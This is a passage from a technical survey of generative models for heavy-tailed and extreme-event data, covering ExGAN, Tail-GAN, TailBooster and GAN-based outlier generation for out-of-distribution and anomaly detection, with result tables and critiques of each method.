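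These theorems assume that the sampler knows α and h exactly. With 100 events beyond the threshold, an estimate of α = 2.5 has a standard error of about 0.25. Lowering α by that amount makes an event of length 10t about 1.8 times as likely, and this factor grows with r. The uniform guarantee therefore fails for any fixed error in α, even if the GAN learns the directions perfectly.

In their experiments, Gupta and Deo simulated 1,000 draws of ten heavy-tailed variables and used the top 10% to estimate the losses of a portfolio:

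| Chance of a larger loss | True loss level | Median estimate | True average loss beyond it | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.48 | 2.55 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| 1% | 5.11 | 5.08 | 8.13 | 8.59 |
| 0.1% | 11.92 | 13.03 | 18.66 | 21.85 |

The medians are good, but at the 0.1% level, 95% of the estimates of the average loss fell between 12.81 and 37.27. This range is too narrow because Gupta and Deo trained the GAN only once, so it leaves out differences between training runs. The threshold also mattered. With 20 variables, the error in the 5% loss level was 1.15% when they used the top 20% of the data and 11.78% when they used the top 10%.

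Gupta and Deo tested joint extremes by examining how a second portfolio behaves when the first suffers a loss in its worst 1%. The largest gap between the true and generated cumulative distributions was 0.058 for SS-GEN, 0.151 for a fitted multivariate Student-t distribution and 0.270 for fresh samples of 1,000 real draws. The last gap is expected because each sample contains only about ten relevant events, and ten exact draws would typically produce a gap that large. With 500 training draws, SS-GEN's lead over the Student-t model was smaller, with gaps of 0.115 and 0.138 respectively. Gupta and Deo did not compare SS-GEN with other heavy-tailed GANs, and their simulated data satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design.

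Lhaut and colleagues point out that applying regular variation to unscaled data requires every variable to have the same tail index, which may not hold for real data. Gupta and Deo warn that the method may fail when different mechanisms dominate at different levels. If thunderstorms cause most days with 50 mm of rain but hurricanes cause every day above 200 mm, the directions learned at 50 mm will be wrong for the largest events.

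### Changing only the loss

All these methods assume a form for the tail. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Generative Learning with Lipschitz-Regularized α-Divergences Allows Minimal Assumptions on Target Distributions*, avoid this by changing the loss and leaving the generator alone. If P is the generated distribution and Q the real one, their loss is

D(P‖Q) = max over g of E_P[g(x)] − E_Q[f*(g(x))]

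The function g is the discriminator, with a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and f* is a fixed convex function that depends on a setting α (unrelated to the tail index). In a Wasserstein GAN, f* would return g(x), and a few enormous values in the real data could make the loss infinite. Here f* never falls below a fixed value, so a real storm of any size can raise the loss by only a limited amount.

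An equivalent formula shows what the loss measures:

D(P‖Q) = min over η of D_α(η‖Q) + L · W(P, η)

The loss compares the generated distribution with the real data through an intermediate distribution η. It adds a term proportional to the Wasserstein distance W between the generated distribution and η to the α-divergence D_α between η and the real data, which depends on probabilities and not on distances. Chen and colleagues proved that for α ≥ 1 this sum is finite whenever the generated distribution has a finite mean, whatever the real distribution is. They also proved that the gradient the generator needs is well defined. A user therefore does not have to estimate ξ or check whether the data have a finite mean.

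A finite loss can still barely penalize a generator for missing the tail. Suppose real storms follow a Pareto distribution with index 1, and a generator reproduces them perfectly up to 100 cm but never produces a larger one. It misses the largest 1% of storms. The Wasserstein distance is infinite, but at α = 1, where D_α is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the new loss is at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Adding the missing storms would therefore barely reduce the loss.

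Chen and colleagues report stable training on heavy-tailed data, including the keystroke times that Huster and colleagues used. But their GAN typically starts from Gaussian noise, so a Lipschitz generator still has light tails far enough out. It can learn the part of the tail that appears in the data, but it has no rule for extending that tail. The same is true of joint extremes. A developer could combine their loss with Pareto GAN's noise, and the finiteness theorem would still apply as long as every generated variable had a shape below 1. This would bring back the need to estimate ξ.

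## How can a GAN be aimed at extreme events or tail risk?

Even a generator with the right tails produces mostly ordinary samples. An engineer who wants to test a drainage system against a 1-in-1,000-day storm would have to generate about a thousand days to get one. A bank may care more about losses on the portfolios it holds than about the shape of every tail. ExGAN, Tail-GAN and TailBooster each concentrate training on the part of the distribution the user cares about.

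### ExGAN: storms of a chosen rarity

*ExGAN* (Bhatia, Jain and Hooi, 2021) lets the user choose a function E(x) that measures how extreme a sample x is, and a probability p. It then aims to generate a realistic sample with a value of E(x) that real data exceed with probability p. In the paper's experiment, x is a map of one day's rain across the United States and E(x) is the total rainfall on the map.

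Very wet days are too rare to train a GAN on them alone, so ExGAN approaches them gradually. Training starts with all n real maps and repeats three steps for k rounds:

1. Train a GAN on the current collection of maps.
2. In round i, keep only the wettest fraction cⁱ of the real maps.
3. Generate new maps, keep the wettest fraction c of them, and use these to bring the collection back to n.

With c = 0.75, each round removes the driest quarter of the distribution. The training record covers 2,557 days from 2010 to 2016. After one round, the collection holds about 1,917 real maps and 640 generated ones. After ten rounds, it holds about 144 real maps and 2,413 generated ones, which together represent the wettest 5.6% of days.

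ExGAN then fits a GPD to the rainfall totals in the final collection. It also trains a new generator, which takes a requested total e as well as the latent noise z. An extra loss term,

|e − E(G(z, e))| / e

penalizes maps whose total misses the request. To ask for a 1-in-1,000-day storm, the user divides 0.001 by 0.056, because the collection contains only the wettest 5.6% of days. The result is about 0.018, or 1 in 56. The GPD converts this probability into a rainfall total, and the generator draws a map with that total. A 100-year flood, which is roughly a 1-in-36,500-day event, becomes a 1-in-2,055 event within the collection.

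#### Speed

The baseline was an ordinary DCGAN with rejection sampling, which generates maps until one falls within 10% of the requested total. An event of probability p takes about 1/p draws to find. ExGAN needs one pass through the network at any p, because the requested total is an input. Bhatia and colleagues measured the time to produce 100 maps:

| Probability p | DCGAN with rejection | ExGAN |
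|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.230 s | 0.002 s |
| 0.01 | 7.564 s | 0.002 s |
| 0.001 | No map in an hour | 0.002 s |
| 0.0001 | No map in an hour | 0.002 s |

In the last two rows, the DCGAN takes longer than rejection alone would explain. By the 1/p rule, it should take about 76 seconds to produce 100 maps at p = 0.001. It produced none in an hour, so it must generate such storms thousands of times too rarely. If its tails were correct, it would have been slow but usable. ExGAN's times exclude its training, which involves eleven GANs instead of one.

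#### Quality

The test maps were from days between January 2017 and August 2020 that were wetter than 95% of the training days. Bhatia and colleagues computed FID with a small network trained on these maps rather than with Inception, so the scores are not comparable with FIDs for photographs. The reconstruction loss measures how closely a generator can reproduce a test map using the best noise vector found by a search.

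| Method | FID | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, most extreme samples | 0.0406 | 0.0292 |
| ExGAN without the repeated rounds | 0.0493 | 0.0166 |
| ExGAN | 0.0236 | 0.0172 |

The better FID comes from the repeated rounds, and the better reconstruction loss comes from the conditional generator. The generator has an advantage in the reconstruction test because it receives each map's true rainfall total. ExGAN's maps missed the requested total by 3.14% on average.

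None of these scores shows whether a storm labelled 1-in-1,000 is that rare. The test period had about 1,340 days, so it would contain only one or two such storms. If the climate had not changed, about 67 days would pass the 95% cut, which is too few to determine the covariance of the 128 features used to compute the FID.

#### Training on generated samples

Each round's GAN learns partly from the previous one's output, so errors can build up. If every GAN produced maps with 2% less rain than its training maps, the totals would be 18% too low after ten rounds without any real data. ExGAN keeps some real maps in every round, and by simple averaging this limits the error in the final collection to about 9%. An error of that size still matters because, in the earlier GPD example with ξ = 0.2, a storm 9% smaller than the 1-in-1,000 level occurs about 1.6 times as often. The GPD would not reveal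 the problem, because 94% of the maps behind it are generated.

Bhatia and colleagues did not measure this build-up, but they varied the number of rounds while keeping the total shift about the same. FID was 0.0367 with two large steps and 0.0223 with 27 small ones. More rounds did no visible harm, perhaps because each GAN had a smaller change to learn. However, results varied widely across the five runs, and FID is a weak test of whether rainfall totals are biased. Bhatia and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee, which they describe as a trade-off of using a GAN.

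ExGAN's storms also have a maximum rainfall at any one place, because the generator's last layer keeps every pixel between −1 and 1, the range to which the rainfall data were scaled. ExGAN can still make a storm more extreme by spreading heavy rain over more of the map.

### Tail-GAN: matching the losses of chosen portfolios

*Tail-GAN* (Cont, Cucuringu and colleagues, 2026) generates price paths for several assets at once. It evaluates the paths by what a set of trading strategies would have lost on them, using two standard measures of risk.

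#### Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall

Suppose a portfolio has ten equally likely results, in thousands of dollars:

−40, −20, −10, −8, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1

Value-at-Risk (VaR) at the 20% level is the threshold for the worst 20% of results, here −20. Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average of those results, here −30. If the worst loss were 400 instead of 40, VaR would stay at −20 but ES would fall to −210, because ES depends on the size of the extreme losses. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) points out that ES exists only if the distribution has a finite mean. For a power-law tail, that requires ξ below 1.

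#### Why the two need a joint score

Training a network to estimate a statistic is easier with a score whose average is lowest at the correct value. Squared error is such a score for the mean, and absolute error is one for the median. VaR also has such a score, but ES on its own does not.

No scoring function always gives its best average score to the true expected shortfall (ES). For example, portfolio A always loses 10, while portfolio B loses 20 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Both have an ES of 10 at the 50% level. If such a function existed, 10 would get the best average score for A and for B, and so also for an even mixture of their loss distributions. But the mixture's ES is 12.5, the average loss in its worst half.

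The difficulty disappears if the network must report VaR as well, because A and B have different VaRs. Once the threshold is known, ES is just an average of the results beyond it, and squared error can score an average. Tail-GAN uses the score

S(v, e, x) = (W/2)·(1[x ≤ v] − q)·(x² − v²) + 1[x ≤ v]·e·(v − x) + q·e·(e/2 − v)

where v and e are the reported VaR and ES, x is an actual result, q is the risk level, and 1[x ≤ v] equals 1 if x is at or below v and 0 otherwise. The constant W must be larger than the ratio of ES to VaR. In the ten-result example, with v fixed at −20, the terms containing e average 0.1e² + 6e. This is lowest at e = −30, the correct ES.

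#### The new game

Tail-GAN's discriminator does not classify single samples as real or generated. It takes a whole batch of results from one strategy, sorts them, and outputs two numbers, v and e. The two networks train on the objective

max over D, min over G: average of S(D(generated results), x) − λ·S(D(real results), x)

where the average runs over all the strategies and over real results x. The second term trains the discriminator to report the correct VaR and ES for real data. The generator can lower the first term only by producing price paths whose VaR and ES fit the real results. Cont and colleagues proved that, for a suitable class of discriminators, this game has the same solution as learning the two risk measures first and training the generator afterwards.

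A second theorem states that some network can match the VaR and ES of every chosen strategy as closely as desired. The required size grows quickly for heavy tails. If the data have finite moments only up to order 1.5, halving the error in ES requires a network about eight times as large. The proof builds a generator that returns one of n fixed scenarios from the real distribution, so it does not show that a network can produce losses worse than those in the n scenarios.

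The score also leaves much of the tail undetermined, because it cannot distinguish between tails with the same VaR and ES. With 100 equally likely results and a 20% level, the worst twenty could be ten losses of 20 and ten of 40, or nineteen losses of 20 and one of 220. Both cases have a VaR of −20 and an ES of −30.

#### Portfolio experiments

Cont and colleagues first simulated five assets, some with heavy-tailed returns, and trained on 50,000 scenarios. They then used real prices of four large US stocks and an index fund, in 15-minute paths. Training covered November 2019 and testing the first week of December. The strategies included fixed portfolios and two kinds of trading rule: trend-following, which bets that price moves will continue, and mean-reversion, which bets that they will reverse. The errors below are average relative errors in VaR and ES at the 5% level:

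| Method | Simulated assets | Real prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenarios from the test distribution | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| VaR and ES taken from the training data | 3.4% | 10.4% |
| Wasserstein GAN | 21.3% | 26.9% |
| Tail-GAN, trained on single assets | 83.3% | 112.8% |
| Tail-GAN, trained on fixed portfolios | 86.7% | 75.8% |
| Tail-GAN, trained on portfolios and trading rules | 4.6% | 10.1% |

The full Tail-GAN was far more accurate than the Wasserstein GAN. The discriminator also helped, since a generator trained without it, directly on the batch's own VaR and ES, had an error of 7.2% on the simulated assets. Tail-GAN estimated risk no better than calculating VaR and ES directly from the training data, but it has the advantage of supplying new scenarios.

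The real-price test also has less data than its 6,300 training paths suggest. The paths start one minute apart and overlap heavily, so they cover about as much time as 420 separate paths, and the worst 5% of those would be 21 paths. The 5% level is not very extreme either. On the simulated assets, a Tail-GAN trained at 5% had an error of 6.4% at the 1% level, compared with 4.3% for fresh samples from the simulation, but the training data still contained about 500 losses that extreme.

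#### Portfolios outside the training set

In the table, the full Tail-GAN is tested on new price data but with the same strategies it trained on. The two restricted versions trained without trading rules, so their test included unfamiliar strategies, and their errors were around 80% or higher. A trading rule's loss depends on the path prices take. A fixed portfolio's loss depends only on where prices end up, so matching it doesn't train the generator to reproduce the path.

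The evidence is better for new mixtures of familiar portfolios. In a test with 20 simulated assets, Cont and colleagues trained Tail-GAN on trading rules and 20 uncorrelated portfolios, chosen by principal component analysis to capture most of the assets' joint movement. They tested it on 50 random mixtures of those portfolios and 40 trading rules. The error was 6.9%, versus 10.4% after training on 50 random portfolios. With 20 real stocks, the error rose to 25.6%, close to the 25.9% from the training data alone. A bank could therefore reasonably use Tail-GAN for reweighted versions of its training portfolios, but it would need to retrain the model before adding a new kind of strategy.

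*Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence on a fixed list. It adds an adversary that searches for the trading policies on which the generated scenarios do worst, and the generator then trains on those policies. Adversarial training uses the same idea, but its adversary changes pixels rather than trading strategies. Unlike Tail-GAN, GAR also takes market conditions as an input when generating scenarios.

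### TailBooster: extremes that have to be possible

Some generated extremes are useless because they could never happen, such as a flight that crosses the country in an hour. *TailBooster* (Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra, 2026) generates extremes and checks for such impossible records. It uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record into a random code and learns to rebuild the record from it, but a GAN could replace it. According to the paper, the closest earlier method is zGAN, which generates outliers for financial records but has no such check.

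The data were 60,767 flights to or from New York State in January 2023. The user names the variables whose extremes matter, here air time and arrival delay, and a group of variables that constrain each other, here the two airports, the distance and the air time. TailBooster then works as follows:

1. For each target variable, pick out the extreme records. These lie more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) below the first quartile or above the third.
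2. Train one generator on all the records and another on each extreme subset.
3. Generate records and discard any whose pair of airports never occurs in the real data.
4. Discard any record whose constrained variables do not fit together.

Steps 1 and 4 are the two layers of the method. Step 4 trains a small autoencoder on the constrained variables of real flights, so it reconstructs familiar combinations accurately and unusual ones poorly. TailBooster rejects a generated flight if its reconstruction error is higher than that of 99% of the real flights. This removed 3,091 of the 62,803 records produced by the generator trained on all the data.

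The check needs no hand-written physics, but it doesn't constrain arrival delay, so an impossible delay would pass. Its threshold would also reject about 1% of real flights, which could include the most unusual ones.

#### Results

Aly and colleagues trained six kinds of regression model to predict air time and delay, using only extreme records for training and testing. The next table gives the average error in minutes for two of the models:

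| Training data | Air time, random forest | Air time, LightGBM | Delay, random forest | Delay, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synthetic | 19.40 | 19.88 | 38.89 | 37.22 |
| TailBooster synthetic | 10.34 | 10.21 | 17.35 | 15.96 |
| Real | 6.34 | 6.45 | 12.09 | 12.13 |
| Real plus TailBooster extremes | 2.57 | 6.23 | 4.49 | 10.73 |

Across all six models, TailBooster's synthetic data reduced the error by 47–49% for air time and 29–57% for delay, compared with ordinary synthetic data. The generated extremes were also harder to tell from real ones, with a classifier's score on long flights falling from 0.92 to 0.54. Real data alone still gave better predictions than either synthetic set.

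The gains in the last row are less certain. Aly and colleagues split only the real dataset into training and test flights. The enlarged set contains the full real dataset, and they do not mention removing the test flights from it. If those flights remained, the models were tested on flights in their training data. This would be consistent with the random forest's unusually large gain, because a random forest can nearly memorize its training records. The generators may also have trained on the test flights.

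The extremes in this study are fairly common. About 6% of flights count as extreme in air time, meaning more than 282 minutes, and many of these are presumably routine coast-to-coast trips. About 9% count as extreme in arrival time. Aly and colleagues used plots, not a numerical score, to judge whether the generated flights were possible, and they list this and the single month of data among the study's limitations.

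### What the user has to specify

| Method | The user supplies | Can it go beyond the record? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExGAN | An extremeness measure and a probability | Yes, through the GPD | Events that the measure ranks as ordinary |
| Tail-GAN | A set of strategies and a risk level | It has no rule for doing so | Losses on other kinds of strategy |
| TailBooster | Target variables and variables that constrain each other | No, since its checks require values within the observed range | Conflicts among variables the user did not list |

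ExGAN needs the least from the user, only a measure that scores how extreme each event is, but a single number can rank events badly. Total rainfall ranks (110, 100) at the two gauges as more extreme than (200, 5), although only the second might flood the town at gauge A. The measure must also be differentiable, because the generator trains on it. Tail-GAN's strategies define harm in more detail and suit a user who knows exactly which losses matter. TailBooster needs some knowledge of which variables belong together. A user who knows an exact rule, such as a maximum aircraft speed, could add it as another filter.

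All three methods need clean data more than an ordinary GAN does. Suppose 0.1% of ExGAN's real maps contain a fault large enough to put them among the wettest days. After ten rounds, these faulty maps would make up 1.8% of the remaining real maps, and the GANs would have been learning to copy them throughout. TailBooster concentrates faults in a similar way. If 0.1% of flights had a falsely long air time, they would make up 1.6% of the long-flight subset. The autoencoder's threshold rejects only 1% of real records, so some copies of the faults could pass the check.

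## Can generated outliers teach a model to recognize unfamiliar inputs?

TailBooster discards generated records that could never occur. Other methods deliberately generate such samples, just outside the data, and train a model to flag inputs that resemble them. These methods aim to detect out-of-distribution samples, such as snow depths sent to a rainfall model, rather than tail events.

An ordinary classifier handles unfamiliar inputs badly because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes it was trained on. A network for handwritten digits can label pure noise as a digit with 91% confidence. The simplest detector flags any input whose top class probability is below a threshold. It works only if the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

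### Samples at the edge of the data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained the classifier itself to be uncertain outside its data. Their loss is

min over θ: E_data[−log P(y|x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ P(·|x))]

P(y|x) is the classifier's probability for label y, U gives every class the same probability, and β weights the second term. With two classes, the KL term is 1.61 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.02 when they are 0.6 and 0.4.

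The second term needs outliers to train on, and where they lie matters. In a test with two clusters of points, Lee and colleagues scattered 100 outliers over a square 100 units wide, and the classifier stayed overconfident near the clusters. When they put the 100 outliers in a square 40 units wide, about six times as densely, the classifier was confident on the clusters and nowhere else in the larger square.

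A GAN can supply nearby outliers automatically. Lee and colleagues added the same KL term to the usual game:

min over G, max over D: E_data[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] + β · E[KL(U ‖ P(·|G(z)))]

The ordinary GAN terms pull generated samples toward the data, and the KL term pushes them to places where the classifier is uncertain. Here are illustrative values for one sample in the two-cluster example, with β = 1 and a classifier that is already uncertain outside the clusters:

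| Position of the sample | D | Class probabilities | GAN term | KL term | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a cluster | 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | −0.69 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Edge of a cluster | 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.36 | 0.02 | −0.34 |
| Far from both | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is lowest when the generated samples lie at the edge of the real data. Each training round updates the discriminator, then the generator, and then the classifier, which learns to label the real data and to be uncertain on the generated samples. Lee and colleagues state that this procedure must converge because every step lowers the objective. The discriminator's step raises the objective, so that argument fails.

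They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When one was the familiar set, the outliers came from the other, from TinyImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object) and from LSUN (photographs of scenes). The detection rates below are the share of outliers flagged when 95% of familiar images pass. AUC is the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random outlier, so 0.5 is chance.

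| Familiar images | Outliers | Detected, ordinary | Detected, with GAN | AUC, ordinary | AUC, with GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% | 0.626 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% | 0.646 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 98.9% | 0.618 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 25.4% | 0.466 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 35.0% | 0.396 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 39.1% | 0.407 | 0.751 |

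The method detected more outliers in every row, and the classifier's accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. But on CIFAR-10 the ordinary classifier did worse than chance, which made it easy to beat. The improved classifier still missed most outliers. Lee and colleagues also tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each outlier set, which a user facing unknown outliers could not do.

### Gaps in the boundary

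*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) found that the samples this method generates cover only part of the boundary, and that the classifier can become confident again further beyond it.

Lee and colleagues showed generated points all around their two clusters, but their classifier had already trained on random outliers from a box around the data, so it was uncertain outside the clusters before GAN training began. Vernekar and colleagues trained both the classifier and the GAN from scratch on clusters centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). Even after much tuning, the generated points lay near the clusters but left parts of the boundary empty.

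A short calculation suggests why. If both clusters have unit variance, an ideal ordinary classifier has log-odds of 20x₁ at horizontal position x₁. The KL term is then about 69 at the inner edge of the right-hand cluster (x₁ = 7), 99 at its centre and 129 at its outer edge (x₁ = 13). So early in training, the generator moves its samples into the gap between the clusters, and the classifier gets no correction on the outer sides.

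A more varied generator might cover more of the boundary. Lee and colleagues tried a term that pushes generated samples apart. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the term raised detection of TinyImageNet from 35.0% to 44.8% but lowered detection of SVHN from 25.4% to 13.2%.

The second problem arises because a ReLU network's class scores eventually change linearly along any straight line. Suppose two class scores grow as 3r and 2r with distance r. The top probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which is 0.73 at r = 1 and 0.99995 at r = 10. Confidence approaches 1 with distance unless two classes share the steepest slope, and nothing in training enforces that. The argument does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. But in the two-cluster test, the classifier was highly confident at many points within 50 units of the origin, even though Vernekar and colleagues had placed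 its training outliers around the clusters by hand.

#### A reject class

Vernekar and colleagues proposed labelling the outliers as an extra class. If that class's score rises fastest in every direction away from the data, the classifier will correctly label distant inputs as outliers with high confidence. In the same test, the new classifier recognized the distant outliers, though they could not guarantee this in general.

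Lee and colleagues had already tried a reject class, with poor results. When trained with SVHN images as the outliers for CIFAR-10, it detected 99.6% of SVHN test images but none from TinyImageNet or LSUN. The uncertainty loss detected about 10% of each. A reject class probably needs training outliers on all sides of the data, and SVHN contains only house numbers.

To surround the data better, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder. It models the data as a thin curved surface in the space of all images, and the method produces two kinds of outlier from it:

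- **Off the surface.** The method moves a real image a short distance at right angles to the surface.
- **On the surface, at its edge.** The method decodes latent codes as far from a class's average as the boundary that contains 95% of its training codes.

If two rain gauges usually agree, the surface would be roughly the line of equal readings. Moving off that line produces readings that disagree, as they would if one gauge jammed, while moving along it could produce (230, 215), a plausible new record storm. A reject class trained on both kinds of outlier would learn to reject the storm as well as the fault.

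The next table compares detection rates for the two methods, again with 95% of familiar images passing. The digits are from MNIST and the clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures.

| Familiar images | Outliers | Lee and colleagues' GAN | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 92.1% | 100% |
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 69.0% | 98.4% |
| Clothing | Digits | 12.6% | 95.9% |
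| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Five kinds of clothing | Five other kinds | 44.2% | 80.3% |

Vernekar and colleagues tuned their method with printed letters as the outliers for digits and handwritten letters as the outliers for clothing. Neither pairing appears in the table, which makes the comparison more believable. Their method was much better in four rows but no better at separating digits 0–4 from 5–9. They tested only greyscale images. Even for these, the surface has 8 dimensions and an image has 784 pixels, so each image has 776 independent directions off the surface. A few random steps sample very little of that space.

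### Searching for wrong confidence

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's goal. Their generator looks for samples that are unlike the data but that the classifier labels confidently, and the classifier then learns to be uncertain on them:

min over θ, max over G and D: E_data[−log P(y|x)] + β · E[KL(P(·|G(z)) ‖ U)] + E_data[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

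The generator and discriminator now maximize the same objective, and the generator competes with the classifier. This resembles adversarial training, except that the adversary creates whole images instead of making small changes to real ones.

In the two-cluster example, this generator would first produce samples on the outer sides of the clusters, where an ordinary classifier is most confident and where Lee and colleagues' generator may produce none. But no term in its training objective keeps its samples close to the data. When Sricharan and Srivastava trained it on handwritten characters, it produced sharp but incomplete pieces of characters, while Lee and colleagues' generator produced what looked like whole ones.

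Sricharan and Srivastava reported an AUC about 12% higher on average than with Lee and colleagues' method when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set. On handwritten characters, with clothing as the outliers, their classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on real clothing images. They published these results mainly as plots. Vernekar and colleagues' argument about distant points still applies, because a finite set of training samples cannot control a ReLU network's confidence in every direction.

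### A deliberately bad generator

Generating samples outside the data also helps a model learn to classify from very few labels. In *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) studied a discriminator that sorts real images into K classes and puts generated ones in an extra class.

They proved that a generator that perfectly matches the distribution of real images need not help this discriminator. The best discriminator then gives the extra class a probability of ½ everywhere, whatever boundaries it has drawn between the real classes. A generator that fills the gaps between classes is more useful, because the discriminator must give every real class a low score in the gaps, which moves the class boundaries there. The proof assumes that generated samples fill the whole gap and that every dense region contains a labelled example.

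To produce such samples, Dai and colleagues penalized density directly:

min over G: −H(p_G) + E_G[log p(x) · 1[p(x) > ε]] + ‖E_G[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)]‖²

The entropy H rewards variety. The middle term penalizes a generated sample only if its density under the real data, p(x), exceeds a threshold ε, and the last term keeps the average features f of generated and real images similar. A GAN cannot compute p(x), so a separately trained density model, PixelCNN++, estimates it. The threshold ε is set so that 10% of real images have a density below it.

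On MNIST with 100 labelled digits, the penalty reduced the number of test errors from 85.0 to 79.5, but the reported spread was about 10, so the gain may be due to chance. On SVHN it lowered the error rate only from 4.25% to 4.19%, because the generated house numbers were already so unrealistic that almost none exceeded the threshold. For the same reason, Dai and colleagues expected no gain on CIFAR-10 and did not train a density model for it. The entropy term lowered the error there from 16.14% to 14.41%. Overall, the bad generator helped, but more because its samples were varied than because of the density penalty.

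Lee and colleagues presented their method partly as a cheaper alternative, because it uses the classifier's uncertainty in place of a density model.

### TailGAN and OMASGAN

Classifier uncertainty is not available when the training data have no class labels. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, returned to density for this case. (Despite its name, TailGAN is unrelated to the Tail-GAN that matches financial losses.) It first trains a GAN that can estimate the density of its own samples. A second generator T starts from the first one's weights and minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

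- the density at T(z), which pushes samples out of the dense region
- the distance from T(z) to the nearest training point, which stops them from going too far
- an entropy term, which spreads them out
- the distance between two noise vectors divided by the distance between their outputs, which grows if different noise gives nearly the same sample

Dionelis and colleagues trained TailGAN on one set of images, then measured how far its samples lay from the nearest images in that set and in others. With MNIST as the training set, the average distance was 472 to digits and 1,490 to images of clothing, a ratio of about 3. The ratios for two earlier methods were 1.7 and 1.1. For X-ray images of baggage, the distance was 319 to normal bags and 741 to bags with items such as knives and bottles.

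These distances do not show that TailGAN found the tail. The published total losses almost exactly equal a hundredth of the distance term plus a hundredth of the last term, so the density term, which was supposed to locate the boundary, must have been close to zero. A large average distance between two sets of images also does not mean a detector can classify each image correctly.

The same researchers dropped density altogether in their next method. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *OMASGAN*, point out that density models often give high likelihood to out-of-distribution samples. OMASGAN works in three stages:

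1. Train an ordinary GAN, with generator G, on the normal data.
2. Train a boundary generator B to make its distribution as different as possible from G's, while penalizing the distance from each of its samples to the nearest sample from G.
3. Retrain the first generator to avoid B's samples, then train a final discriminator to separate B's samples from real and newly generated normal ones.

Stage 2 can stop near the boundary because a measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum once two distributions no longer overlap. Moving B's samples further away then only increases the distance penalty. B also has a term like the last one in TailGAN's objective to prevent collapse.

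Dionelis and colleagues tested OMASGAN by treating each class in turn as the anomaly and training on the other nine. The average AUC was 0.85 on MNIST and 0.71 on CIFAR-10, which beat every comparison method by at least 0.24 on MNIST and 0.07 on CIFAR-10. TailGAN was one of the methods compared on MNIST, so its AUC there was at most about 0.61. Much of OMASGAN's performance came from retraining. On CIFAR-10, its AUC rose from 0.57 after stage 1 to 0.64 with the retrained generator and 0.71 with the final discriminator. But CIFAR-10 results differed by 0.05 between random seeds, so the 0.07 lead is uncertain.

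### DOPING: rare cases that should pass

All these detectors can raise false alarms on unusual but genuine inputs. In *DOPING*, Lim, Loo and colleagues (2018) also generated samples near the edge of the data, but added them to the training set as normal cases.

DOPING uses an adversarial autoencoder, in which a discriminator makes the codes follow a Gaussian distribution. Common records end up near the centre and rare ones near the edge. DOPING takes roughly the outermost tenth of the training codes, leaves out the most extreme, and picks random points between the remaining codes and their nearest neighbours. It then decodes these points and adds the resulting records to the training data. The method needs no labels and can be used with any anomaly detector.

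Lim and colleagues tested it with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that become isolated after few splits. The training set had 4,750 images of the digit 4 and 250 of other digits. Adding 500 generated images cut the false-alarm rate from 31% to 26%, with 80% of anomalies detected in both cases. AUC rose from 0.838 to 0.866, and to 0.874 with a longer code. Adding images with random noise or elastic distortion raised AUC only to 0.842 and 0.843, respectively. Many of the earlier false alarms lay in the same region as the generated images, which supports Lim and colleagues' explanation.

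When the generated samples were too far from the centre, the detector did worse than with no extra data, because it learned to accept real anomalies.

They also tried four medical datasets, scoring each by the geometric mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies detected). The average rose from 0.631 to 0.669, compared with 0.646 for the better of two standard oversampling methods. The largest gain came from a dataset with only six anomalies. Without that dataset, the average rises from 0.620 to 0.642.

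DOPING and OMASGAN therefore give opposite labels to samples from much the same region. The right label depends on what the real data contain there. For the flood model, the new storm at (230, 215) should be accepted and a faulty reading nearby rejected, but distance from the other data is not enough to distinguish them.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Newer systems generate outliers with diffusion models. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, combine one with an adversarial attack. Their method has four steps:

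1. Train an image encoder whose features match the text codes that the diffusion model takes as input.
2. Attack the features of every training image in small steps, and count the steps until the predicted class changes.
3. Take the features that needed the fewest steps, push them across the class boundary, and continue a little further.
4. Turn the results into images with the diffusion model, and use these as training outliers.

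The attack takes the same kind of steps as PGD, but it changes features instead of pixels, in order to move them out of the familiar class.

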